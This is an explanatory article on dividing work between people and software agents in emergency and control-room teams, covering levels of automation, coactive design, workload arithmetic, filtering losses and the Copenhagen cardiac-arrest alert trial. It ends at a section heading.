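# Allocation of functions between humans and software agents in human-agent teams

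## Time-critical teams and the software agents in them

A human-agent team is a group of people and software agents who depend on each other to reach a common goal. A software agent is a program that pursues a set task with some independence. It can be a model that raises a single kind of alert, or a system built on a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, that can read and write text and operate other software. Some emergency dispatch centres, disaster control rooms and military headquarters now use such teams. They have to divide the work between people and software, which researchers call the allocation of functions. A function is a piece of work the team must get done, such as sorting incoming reports or choosing which crew to send. Designers can assign a function in advance or let it move between people and agents during the work.

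In a hypothetical emergency call, a man reports that his wife has collapsed. The dispatcher asks for the address and whether the woman is breathing, and types as he answers. A speech model analyzes the same audio, and forty seconds into the call, an alert for suspected cardiac arrest appears on the dispatcher's screen. The husband has just told the dispatcher that his wife is "sort of breathing", which could mean ordinary breaths or the gasping that can follow when a heart stops. The dispatcher can have him start chest compressions now or ask another question first.

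A dispatcher shows compliance when she acts on an alert, and reliance when she takes the absence of an alert to mean that the patient is not in cardiac arrest and does not ask about breathing. An alert's usefulness depends on its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true. If the model raised 50 alerts in a week and 10 of those patients were in cardiac arrest (illustrative figures), the value is 10/50, or 20 per cent. This value does not count the arrests the model missed, so it can guide her compliance but not her reliance. A dispatcher who orders compressions because of an alert, even though the caller reports that his wife is sitting up and talking, shows automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over other evidence.

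Authority is the right to carry out or stop an action. In this centre, only the dispatcher has the authority to send an ambulance, although the model does part of the recognising. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) makes the same distinction for research teams. It separates the questions of what work there is and who performs it from the question of who may turn the result into a decision with consequences. For instance, a critic program might find a fault but have no right to halt the work. Accountability is a further matter and falls on whoever must explain an outcome and bear its consequences, which could be the dispatcher, her supervisor or the official who bought the model.

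Recognising the arrest and sending the crew are taskwork, the job itself. The model also adds teamwork, the informing, checking and coordinating that any division of work creates. The dispatcher has to notice the box, weigh it against what she hears, and perhaps explain later why she overrode it. None of this was part of her job before the model was introduced, and a plan that covers only taskwork will omit it.

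### What makes a team time-critical

A team is time-critical, rather than just busy, when decisions lose value with delay, information arrives faster than people can read it, and errors are hard to reverse.

Air traffic control is an old example. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) pointed out in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* that an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for instructions. A controller can therefore only change its path, and a late instruction leaves less of that path to change. Search and rescue on the ground moves more slowly but can still overwhelm its leader. In *Towards a Model of Agent-Assisted Team Search*, Sukthankar, Sycara and colleagues describe how the incident commander, who directs a wilderness search, must take in information from every field team and may set the wrong priorities because of a false clue or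 a hunch. Field teams also accidentally leave gaps in the ground they cover. These gaps are hard to correct because the map shows the area as searched, and the missing person may be in one of them.

A commander can quickly become overloaded with reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 reports arrive each hour and she needs two minutes to read each one. She can read 30 an hour, so the backlog grows by ten every hour. After three hours, 30 reports are unread, which is an hour's reading, and some of them might have changed the plan if she had seen them on arrival. A second reader would clear the backlog, but the two would use some of the time they gained to tell each other what they had found. A software agent could sort all the reports as they arrive, but the commander would have to trust its sorting or spend time checking it.

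Waiting for one more report makes an irreversible mistake less likely but increases the harm from delay. Software agents are attractive in time-critical teams because they act quickly, but this is also dangerous because they can take a wrong action as quickly as a right one.

### The Fitts list

Ten psychologists planning research for the US Air Navigation Development Board wrote the 1951 air traffic report, with Paul Fitts as editor. They argued that any decision to build a piece of equipment depends on the question "What should men do and what should machines do?" Part of their answer was a list of eleven abilities, now known as the Fitts list.

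| People did better (1951) | Machines did better (1951) |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals; applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
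| Inductive reasoning (drawing a general principle from many observations) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries rested on measurements. In one experiment that Fitts and colleagues cited, pilots began the flight blindfolded and disoriented, then saw their instruments and had to level the aircraft. They took 1.55 seconds on average to start moving the controls; an automatic pilot would have reacted much sooner. Other claims were closer to informed opinion, and Fitts and colleagues marked them as such. For example, they admitted that their information on overload was sketchy. They noted that automatic telephone exchanges had collapsed completely in disasters, when human switchboard operators would probably have got at least some calls through.

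They also had doubts about having a machine do the work while a person watches it. People with little to do grow bored and inattentive, and someone who must take over in an emergency needs to have been following the situation beforehand. The psychologists preferred to have machines monitor people, with equipment that would, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

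The Fitts list compares people with "present-day machines", and Fitts and his colleagues warned that they could not foresee what later machines would do. Software now recognises speech and images, drafts plans and tries several solutions to one problem, so perception, improvisation and induction are no longer clearly human strengths. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends it as a rough general theory of automation, against critics who say it is static and ignores the organisation around the work.

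### Four stages and ten levels

Dividing work by ability is awkward because a single decision to send a crew draws on several rows of the table at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) sets out the ten levels of the usual scale, abbreviated below.

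| Level | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
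| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program's own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, leaving the person out |

In the invented dispatch centre, the software automatically transcribes the call and looks up the phone's location, then displays both, which puts acquisition at about level 7. For analysis, it offers a single reading, suspected cardiac arrest, which the dispatcher may reject (level 4). It then lists the three nearest free crews for her to choose from (level 3). She radios the crew herself, so the last stage is at level 1. Calling this centre "highly automated" or "mostly manual" would be equally misleading. The numbers for the early stages are approximate because the scale's wording fits decisions better than data gathering. Cummings also notes that the scale deals mainly with whether the person or the program makes the final decision, and much less with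 how they might work together.

When nobody responds, a level 5 agent keeps waiting for approval, while a level 6 agent acts once the time for a veto has passed. If the dispatcher is busy with another caller for a minute, the level 5 agent sends no ambulance in that time, but the level 6 agent sends one, possibly the wrong one. Which level is safer for a given function depends on whether delay or a mistaken action does more harm.

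The level can also change. During a flood, the centre might let the software assign crews to minor calls subject to veto, then go back to requiring approval when the queue shortens. Passing a decision from agent to person or back in this way is called transfer of control.

### Three roles for an agent

A level of automation specifies how much the agent does at some stage, but not whom it works for. Lewis, Sycara and Payne, in *Agent Roles in Human Teams*, distinguish three roles for an agent: helping one person with their own task, filling a role in the team much as a human member would, and supporting the team as a whole by helping members communicate and coordinate.

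In their laboratory task, three people sit at networked stations and identify radar contacts in a simulation of a missile cruiser's command centre. Alpha works out whether a contact is an aircraft, a ship or a submarine. Bravo judges whether it is military or civilian, and Charlie judges whether it is peaceful or hostile. Charlie also leads the team and finally shoots at the contact or clears it. Each judgement depends on five readings. The person making it can call up only three, and the other two are on a colleague's menu. Each new reading replaces the previous one on the screen, so the players have to remember values while they ask each other for more.

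One agent in this task was a clipboard that kept the readings Alpha had already looked up and filled them in on Alpha's screen. It helped one person, as the cardiac arrest model does in the dispatch example. A team version also collected what Bravo and Charlie found and passed each value to whoever needed it. Another team agent displayed a checklist of who had access to which data. To study an agent in the role of team member, Lewis and colleagues used a version of the task with a single human operator, in which the agent could make the whole judgement between aircraft, ship and submarine itself and report how certain it was.

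Filling a human role is the hardest of these assignments. According to Sukthankar and colleagues, such an agent must do its own job competently, criticise the team's errors and suggest other courses of action unprompted. An agent that supports the team must anticipate what information a colleague will need and prioritise tasks. Designers of a personal assistant must model its user's preferences, judge when the user can be interrupted, and determine when a decision should pass between the user and the agent.

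A person and an agent can also share a task. Lewis and colleagues describe agents that perform a task while a person keeps the right to approve or reject the result. They also describe critics, agents that do the same work as the person in parallel and point out where the two answers differ. Critics suit jobs in which the expert knows far more than the program but may still overlook something simple.

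Researchers disagree about when a program counts as a teammate. *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* (Lum, 2023) reports that most require autonomy. On this view, automation does what its programmers specified and gives the same output for the same input, while an autonomous system can set its own goals and respond to events without human direction. The definition of a software agent used here covers both, because even a simple alert can change what a dispatcher does next.

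### From single-purpose programs to language-model agents

The agents in the radar experiments had narrow jobs, and their designers could list nearly everything they might do. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that agents built on language models are different. Such an agent chooses its own sequence of steps, uses other programs and changes its plan as it works, so its specification no longer determines what it will do. It produces fluent summaries and explanations, but it is hard to judge from the text alone how well the evidence supports them. Its behaviour can also change from one week to the next, because the supplier updates the model or somebody alters its instructions, memory or access to tools, so a crew may find itself working with an agent that behaves differently from the one it trained with.

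Both types are used in time-critical work. The model that Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested on live calls only flags suspected cardiac arrest. The US military's Maven system, which combines sensor feeds and intelligence for staff who select targets, now includes language models.

Planned use of an agent follows the division of functions that designers and commanders set, while ad hoc use gives the agent a function nobody assigned to it. General-purpose agents make ad hoc use very easy. A cardiac arrest model cannot draft an evacuation order, but a language-model agent may well draft one for anyone who types the request, whether or not it was meant for that job. General-purpose agents also make it harder to work out afterwards who contributed what. A summary on a commander's screen may combine a caller's words, another agent's guess and a supervisor's correction without distinguishing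 them. To separate them, the team needs a provenance record, a log of where each piece of information came from and which person or agent changed it.

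## Listing the functions and dividing them on paper

Designers can divide a team's work on paper before anyone has bought or written the software. They list the functions, mark which ones depend on each other, draft several divisions, check each draft and choose one. In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) argue for doing this early, because the division determines what the software must do, what its screens must show and what people must train for. Once the software exists, a redesign may cost too much, and the organisation then tries to make up for a bad division with procedures and training.

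Roth, Sushereba and Militello (2019) reviewed the available methods and found that most documented projects had used only one. They recommend combining four activities: analysing the demands of the work, exploring different ways to divide it between people and machines, examining how the parties would depend on each other in routine and unexpected conditions, and comparing the alternatives. They place the study of dependencies after the exploration of alternatives, but designers also have to look for dependencies earlier. Some are visible before anyone assigns the functions, because one function needs the result of another whoever performs it, while others appear only once designers have drafted who does what.

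### Listing the functions and marking dependencies

In an invented flood control room, a coordinator receives 240 messages an hour from residents, crews, river gauges and the police. The room's functions include sorting the messages by urgency, passing each one to the right desk, plotting flooded streets on a map, estimating which streets will flood next, closing roads, choosing which crew to send and telling callers how long they will wait. Each entry in the list names a result without specifying who produces it. "Check the message screen" would be a poor entry because it assumes that a person does the sorting. The list also needs functions needed when things go wrong, such as working out whether a river gauge that has stopped reporting is broken or under water.

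Next, the designers mark which functions depend on others. Choosing a crew depends on the map, and the map depends on the sorted messages. Some links are easy to miss. Feigh and Pritchett describe an aircraft in which the pilot moves the control column while an automatic throttle manages the engines. On paper these are separate jobs, but pitch and speed affect each other, so when the throttle changes the speed, the pilot has to correct the pitch. Similarly, if the police liaison officer in the flood room closes roads while a software agent plans crew routes, any closure can block a route the agent has just given out. The designers can assign both functions to one party or make sure that each closure reaches the agent at once.

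### What each party must observe, predict and direct

Coactive design is a method for working out what people and machines need from each other when they share a job. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed it for robots in *Coactive Design* (2014), but it applies equally well to software agents. They call a dependency hard when one party cannot do the job without the other, as when a load is too heavy for a robot to lift alone. A dependency is soft when one party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning that it has started to rain. They suspect, from observation rather than measurement, that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies.

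To manage either kind, the parties need three things. Observability means each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible to the others. Predictability means its actions are regular enough for the others to plan around. Directability means each party can influence what the others do, by an order, a suggestion or a warning. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had earlier asked for only observability and directability, but they counted seeing what a machine will do next as part of observability.

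All three apply in both directions. The flood coordinator needs to see what the agent has hidden from her, and the agent needs to be told which road closures she has ordered. Johnson and colleagues warn against maximising any of the three, since too much information can do as much harm as too little.

Their tool for finding these needs is the interdependence analysis table. The designers break the job into functions and list the knowledge, skill, sensing and judgement each one requires. They then name one party as the performer and the others as supporters, and give each a colour. To explore another division, they change the performer and colour the table again.

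| Colour | Party performing the function | Party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must supply what the performer lacks |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Part of the flood room's table might look like this, with the agent as performer and the coordinator as supporter (illustrative).

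| Function | Agent | Coordinator | Needs that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort messages by urgency | Yellow | Yellow | She can open the hidden messages, knows which kinds the agent holds back, and can restore one or change the rule |
| Count the pumps still in store | Green | Red | She needs only the total |
| Choose which crew to send | Orange | Orange | She tells the agent which crews are exhausted; it waits for her entry before ranking the rest; she can strike out any crew |

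The colours show designers where to focus. In the last row, the agent has each crew's location but not its hours, so it will recommend a crew that has worked for fourteen hours unless the coordinator has a way to tell it. A yellow performer with only red supporters would be worse, because the function would sometimes fail and nobody could catch the failure.

Johnson and colleagues use an earlier robot to show how needs become a design. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could tell from a picture, so the robot had to ask for help predictably, the person had to see the obstacle, and the answer had to change what the robot did. The designer gave the person a handheld screen that showed an image and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

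A remedy can also create new dependencies. A blind person may rely on a guide dog, but then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, once the flood room has an agent that hides messages, somebody needs a way to get them back. Designers therefore have to go through the table again after each change.

Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through disaster tasks over a slow connection. The team came first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. One task was to pick up a hose. The team at first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and the automatic replay gave the operator no chance to do so either. After many failures, the engineers let the operator step through the script, and later let them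 change, repeat or skip steps. In the five hose runs, the robot used 50 scripts, about half of which ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

The team also kept a slow, manual way of moving each joint of the robot's arm. Operators used it for only one per cent of arm commands, but without it they would have failed three of the five runs. A designer comparing average performance would probably have removed it.

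The victory is weaker evidence for the method than the script episode, in which automation failed where the table had indicated it would. The contest had no second team with the same engineers and a different method, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without coactive design.

### The dispute over comparison lists

An interdependence table needs a performer for each function, and designers commonly choose one by comparing the abilities of people and machines, as the Fitts list does. A survey of practitioners' opinions, cited by de Winter and Dodou, found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique in the 1990s. Most later methods also start by comparing people with automation, and according to *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, they nearly always consider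 the strengths of individuals rather than those of the team.

In 1963, Jordan accepted the facts in the lists but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that comparing them requires describing the person in a machine's terms, and that anything that can be described that way can in principle be built. The comparison therefore leads engineers to "design the man out of the system". Jordan and later critics wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary.

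*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the operators who remain in process plants and cockpits after a designer has automated whatever he can. They are left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support for doing them. In practice, they watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be a novice when an emergency comes. The operator also lacks the feel for the current situation that comes from running the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before a shift to acquire it.

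Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If designers installed the computer because human judgement was too slow or too poor, the operator also has no good basis for deciding when to overrule it. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

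Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), go further and reject the question of who does what. Comparison lists treat automation as substitution, in which a machine takes over a piece of work and everything else stays the same. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes the work itself, so people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They would instead ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

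De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a theory whose purpose is to explain which functions end up automated. They say it does this well, since machines generally do the routine and repetitive work, while people diagnose, plan and decide. The list is also simple and gives a definite answer for each kind of function. They object that theories of complementarity don't settle whether to automate a particular function and are hard to prove wrong. They add that the 1951 report anticipated much of Bainbridge's argument, including the loss of skill among pilots who rely on the autopilot. Fitts himself was more critical of the list, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

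The defence succeeds as an explanation of past decisions to automate, but it gives a designer little help because it does not show whether those decisions were good. De Winter and Dodou themselves say that the list should not guide engineering decisions. Their claim that it holds over time is also weaker now that software improvises and reasons inductively too. A designer who follows the list today will leave people a smaller and odder set of tasks, which makes Bainbridge's objection stronger than it was in 1983.

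Dekker and Woods are right that substitution is a poor picture of what happens, but they reject too much. Staff in a flood room cannot work out how the coordinator and the agent will work together until somebody has proposed what each will do. Even coactive design, which centres on cooperation, begins with a list of functions and a judgement of who can perform them. It therefore makes sense to use a comparison of abilities as a first screen. It can rule out a party that plainly cannot do a function, and show where neither party is good enough and the function needs redesign. It should not settle the cases in which both could do the work, because those depend on what else each party has to do and how much coordination the division would create.

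### Five requirements for a draft

Feigh and Pritchett drew up five requirements for checking a draft allocation. The first is that each party can perform every function assigned to it, taken individually. This is the only requirement that a comparison list addresses, and designers often apply it too generously to machines. They ask whether the software can carry out the function in expected conditions, but with a human colleague they would also ask who will answer for the result. Feigh and Pritchett want authority to match responsibility, by which they mean accountability. If the agent in the flood room may dispatch crews but the coordinator must answer for where they go, she needs the time and information to oversee the agent. Otherwise she can only trust it, and if it is wrong, the organisation may record her trust as human error.

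Each party must also be able to perform all its functions together under realistic conditions. Automation usually lowers the average workload but sometimes creates sudden peaks that the average doesn't show. For example, when an air traffic controller changes a flight's route, the crew of a highly automated aircraft may have to reprogram it while answering the controller and looking for new charts. The quiet periods between peaks bring the boredom that Fitts and colleagues warned of in 1951. A person's functions should also make sense as a job, because functions that share the same information take less effort to perform than a collection of whatever the software could not do.

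The third requirement concerns teamwork, which depends on how the functions are divided and must also meet the first two requirements. Software is often clumsy at teamwork because it cannot sense, as a colleague might, that someone is too busy to be interrupted. Bainbridge argues that people assisted by a computer must know which tasks it is handling and how, or they will have the same problems as a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

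The division must also suit how the work unfolds over time. It should not disrupt established procedures, and it should let people change their approach when conditions change. When software forces people to follow one fixed sequence of steps, they tend to work around it or stop using it. Changing the division during the work can relieve an overloaded person, but it also makes the situation harder to predict.

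Finally, an organisation should decide the division deliberately. It can easily end up with a division that nobody chose if it buys a product and its staff take on whatever the product cannot do.

Feigh and Pritchett based these five requirements on a literature review and on argument, and did not test whether teams that meet all of them perform better. They also say that no single division suits every operation, and that many problems appear only in simulation or actual use. The list is useful for rejecting bad drafts but can't be used to rank the acceptable ones.

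### Checking the workload with numbers

The second and third requirements can be assessed with arithmetic. In the flood room, suppose the coordinator takes 20 seconds to read and sort a message. At 240 messages an hour, she has 4,800 seconds of work to do in 3,600 seconds. An agent now reads every message, passes 60 on to her and files the other 180 out of her sight. She reads only a quarter of the messages, but the agent saves her less than 75 per cent of her time, because each hour she also opens nine of the hidden messages to check its sorting and spends 45 seconds correcting each of ten messages it has sent to the wrong desk. All the figures are illustrative.

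| Coordinator's work per hour | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | 240 × 20 = 4,800 s | 60 × 20 = 1,200 s |
| Sampling hidden messages | none | 9 × 20 = 180 s |
| Correcting misrouted messages | none | 10 × 45 = 450 s |
| Total | 4,800 s | 1,830 s |

In general, if *N* messages arrive and each takes *t* seconds to read, while the agent passes on *p*, the person samples *s* hidden ones and corrects *m* errors at *c* seconds each, then

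saving = 1 − (*pt* + *st* + *mc*) / *Nt*

Here that is 1 − 1,830/4,800, or 62 per cent. The missing 13 percentage points go to teamwork that did not exist before the agent was introduced. On these figures the agent is still well worth having, because it would have to misroute 76 messages an hour before corrections and sampling cancelled out its savings.

The result is more fragile in other respects. If the river rises and 480 messages arrive in an hour, with everything else in proportion, the coordinator has 3,660 seconds of work, slightly more than an hour. Somebody who had counted only her reading time would have expected 2,400 seconds of work and 20 spare minutes.

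The calculation also assumes that the 60 remaining messages take no longer to read than the average one. They may well be harder, because an agent that sorts by urgency removes the simple messages first. Bainbridge observed that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts. If each remaining message took 40 seconds, the total at the normal rate would be 3,030 seconds and the saving would be 37 per cent.

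The amount of checking matters most. If the coordinator samples nine of the 180 hidden messages, a message that the agent wrongly hid has a 5 per cent chance of being among them. A worried coordinator might read all 180 instead, but her work would then take 1,200 + 3,600 + 450 = 5,250 seconds, more than it took without the agent. Bainbridge cites a similar case, a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer's work.

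### Choosing between the drafts

Roth and colleagues end by weighing alternatives because they do not expect any one division to be best on every count. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) takes the main conclusion of their review to be that a good method should show what each option gains and gives up. Ernst, Militello and Roth later extended the approach. Their version has six activities, and its additions include modelling and simulation before the final comparison. They applied it to possible crews for a US Army reconnaissance aircraft. Simulation helps with the fourth requirement in particular, since a table of hourly totals does not show when two demands fall in the same minute.

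One alternative to the agent in the flood room is a second human reader. Suppose the two people spend ten minutes of each hour briefing each other on what they have read. The messages take 4,800 seconds of work and the briefings take 1,200, since they occupy both people. The total of 6,000 seconds is within the 7,200 available, so the pair can keep up, and a person reads every message. If the messages and briefings double, the work takes 12,000 seconds and the pair quickly falls behind. The coordinator with an agent would be barely over her limit in that hour, but even on a normal night, 171 messages an hour would not be read by a person.

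A third draft combines the two: the agent passes 60 messages to the coordinator, and the second person reads the 180 it has hidden. Together they have 5,250 seconds of work, well within the 7,200 available. But the coordinator has only 1,650 seconds of it, while the second reader has 3,600 and spends the whole hour on messages that the agent has already judged unimportant. That draft fails the second requirement, and it gives a person the kind of monitoring that people do badly. Moving the corrections to the second reader would add to that person's load. Giving the coordinator 60 of the hidden messages would leave her with 2,850 seconds of work and her colleague with 2,400, not counting the time they need to communicate.

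In the rebalanced draft, a person sees every message when messages arrive at the normal rate, but this requires paying another salary. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often the agent hides an important message and what happens when it does. The designers could estimate how often by running the agent on messages from past floods.

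## Deciding what the agent shows, ranks and leaves out

Running the flood-room agent on old messages would show how often it hides something important, but not why. A message passes through several steps before it reaches the coordinator's screen, and any of them can lose a fact. Designers need to know which step lost it, because improving the ranking won't help if the agent never recorded the fact.

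### From incoming message to screen

In the invented flood room, a resident reports that water is coming under the door at 14 Mill Lane and that her mother cannot manage the stairs. The table gives an illustrative example of how a typical filter would handle her message at each step.

| Step | What the agent does | What the team can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Take in reports | Reads texts and web forms | Anything said over the radio or across the room |
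| Extract facts | Records "14 Mill Lane, water at door" | The mother who cannot manage the stairs |
| Merge duplicates | Combines the message with one from number 16 | The second household |
| Score | Gives it low urgency because the water is shallow | Dangers that the scoring does not cover |
| Apply a threshold or ranking | Shows the top 60 messages of the hour; this one is 75th | The message itself |
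| Summarise | Reports "minor flooding around Mill Lane" | The address, the time and any doubt the caller expressed |
| Send to a role | Passes the summary to the desk that closes roads | The rescue desk's chance to act |

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025), a survey, describes Crisis2Sum, a real summariser with much the same design. It retrieves documents, reranks them, extracts facts, clusters them, fuses each cluster and selects what goes into the summary. Small losses build up along such a chain. If each of the seven steps in the table kept 97 per cent of the important facts, and the losses were independent, only 81 per cent (0.97⁷) would reach the right desk.

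Omissions are hardest to notice when the information never reaches the agent. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the Copenhagen cardiac arrest model on live calls. The emergency service received 226,130 calls during the test, but the model analysed only 169,049 of them because its servers were too small and sometimes went down. On the other 57,081 calls, dispatchers saw no alert and could not tell whether the model had found nothing or had not been running. Other information never exists in electronic form. Lewis and colleagues give the examples of morale and the political effect of a military action, which an agent cannot take into account until somebody puts them into terms it can use.

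Merging can remove a report because too few others resemble it. Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) compared their system with an earlier one, SmartBook, in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*. On a varied collection of humanitarian documents, SmartBook formed many clusters of only two documents. It discards clusters that small, so a substantial part of the collection never reached its reports. The resulting reports were shorter and simpler, and experts rated them highly for ease of use. In a flood, the same rule would discard the only message about a crack in an embankment, because it would be in a cluster by itself.

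Most scoring concerns relevance or urgency and ignores whether a claim is likely to be true. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, tried to assess this too. They had a language model compare claims from more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes with the US Geological Survey's estimates of the impact at each place. The model rated each claim's plausibility from 1 to 5, and its confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. An analyst can then put surprising claims in a separate report. A filter that dropped implausible claims would also drop the first news of a collapse that the official estimate had not predicted. Douglas and colleagues set out to test whether the ratings varied and whether they changed the resulting reports, so the study does not show how often the ratings are right.

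A threshold and a ranked list fail differently when the workload rises. If 80 urgent messages arrive in an hour, a list of the top 60 leaves out at least 20 of them, however good the scores are. A threshold lets all 80 through, and the coordinator falls behind.

### How many alerts are true

An alert is a filter with only two outputs, yes or no. Its positive predictive value depends on its sensitivity (the share of real cases that set off an alert), its specificity (the share of other cases that do not), and how common real cases are.

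positive predictive value = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

true alerts = sensitivity × real cases

false alerts = (1 − specificity) × other cases

In Copenhagen, the model analysed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest. Its sensitivity was 85.0 per cent and its specificity 97.4 per cent, so it identified about 940 of the arrests, missed about 170, and wrongly flagged about 4,400 other calls.

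| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 944 | 166 | 1,110 |
| No cardiac arrest | 4,366 | 163,573 | 167,939 |
| Total | 5,310 | 163,739 | 169,049 |

Of the 5,310 alerts, 944 were true, a positive predictive value of 17.8 per cent. The model's specificity was 97.4 per cent, but it still raised false alerts on 2.6 per cent of almost 168,000 calls without an arrest. If arrests had been ten times as common, the same model would have had a positive predictive value of about 70 per cent. A dispatch centre therefore needs its own rate of real cases, as well as the supplier's figures for sensitivity and specificity, to estimate how many alerts will be true.

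The model had looked promising on recordings. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran it on 108,607 calls from 2014. It recognised 84.1 per cent of the arrests, in a median of 44 seconds, while the dispatchers had recognised 72.5 per cent, in a median of 54 seconds.

The trial on live calls ran from September 2018 to December 2019 with the same model. Every second, the model recalculated the probability of an arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a preset threshold, a program randomly either showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but those who heeded it were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 calls, then used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to identify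 the real arrests. After they excluded some of these, such as calls in which somebody had already started CPR (chest compressions, with or without rescue breaths), 654 arrests remained, 318 with a visible alert and 336 with a suppressed one.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 min | about 1.7 min |
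| Calls in which the dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (*P* = .15, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 times in 100). However, the model was more sensitive than the dispatchers across all the calls it analysed (85.0 per cent versus 77.5 per cent).

One reason the alerts did not help is that dispatchers without them already recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests the model flagged, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. By a standard approximation, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

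The alerts also changed little about how dispatchers worked. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared. They apparently kept asking their own questions until they were satisfied. In 22 calls, they never recognised the arrest despite an alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues blame poor compliance, say they should have trained the dispatchers more, and want fewer false alerts. They also note that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and then done better on calls without them, which would have narrowed the gap. The trial cannot separate these causes.

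If dispatchers had seen and followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac arrest response, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. This would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 per cent.

### Choosing the threshold

Whether 28 extra ambulances are worth one more recognised arrest depends on the harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that a case is real. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alert, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. An alert is the cheaper choice when

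*p* > cost of a false alert / (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss)

Suppose a dispatch service judges that missing a cardiac arrest does 24 times as much harm as a false alert (an invented ratio). The model should then raise an alert when the probability of arrest is above 1/(1 + 24), or 4 per cent. For a call with a 6 per cent probability, the expected harm is 0.06 × 24 = 1.44 units without an alert and 0.94 × 1 = 0.94 units with one, so the model should raise the alert. Most alerts near this threshold will be false, which the service accepted when it chose the threshold. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't by itself show that the threshold is wrong.

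The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about four in a hundred of the calls the model puts at 4 per cent are arrests. It also assumes that somebody acts on the alert, which the Copenhagen dispatchers often did not do, and that every false alert does the same harm. If frequent false alerts also make people slower to respond to true ones, each does more harm than the wasted journey. In the example, raising the harm of a false alert from 1 unit to 4 would raise the threshold to 4/28, or 14 per cent, so designers who counted only the wasted ambulance journeys would set it too low.

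### What alerts and silence do to people

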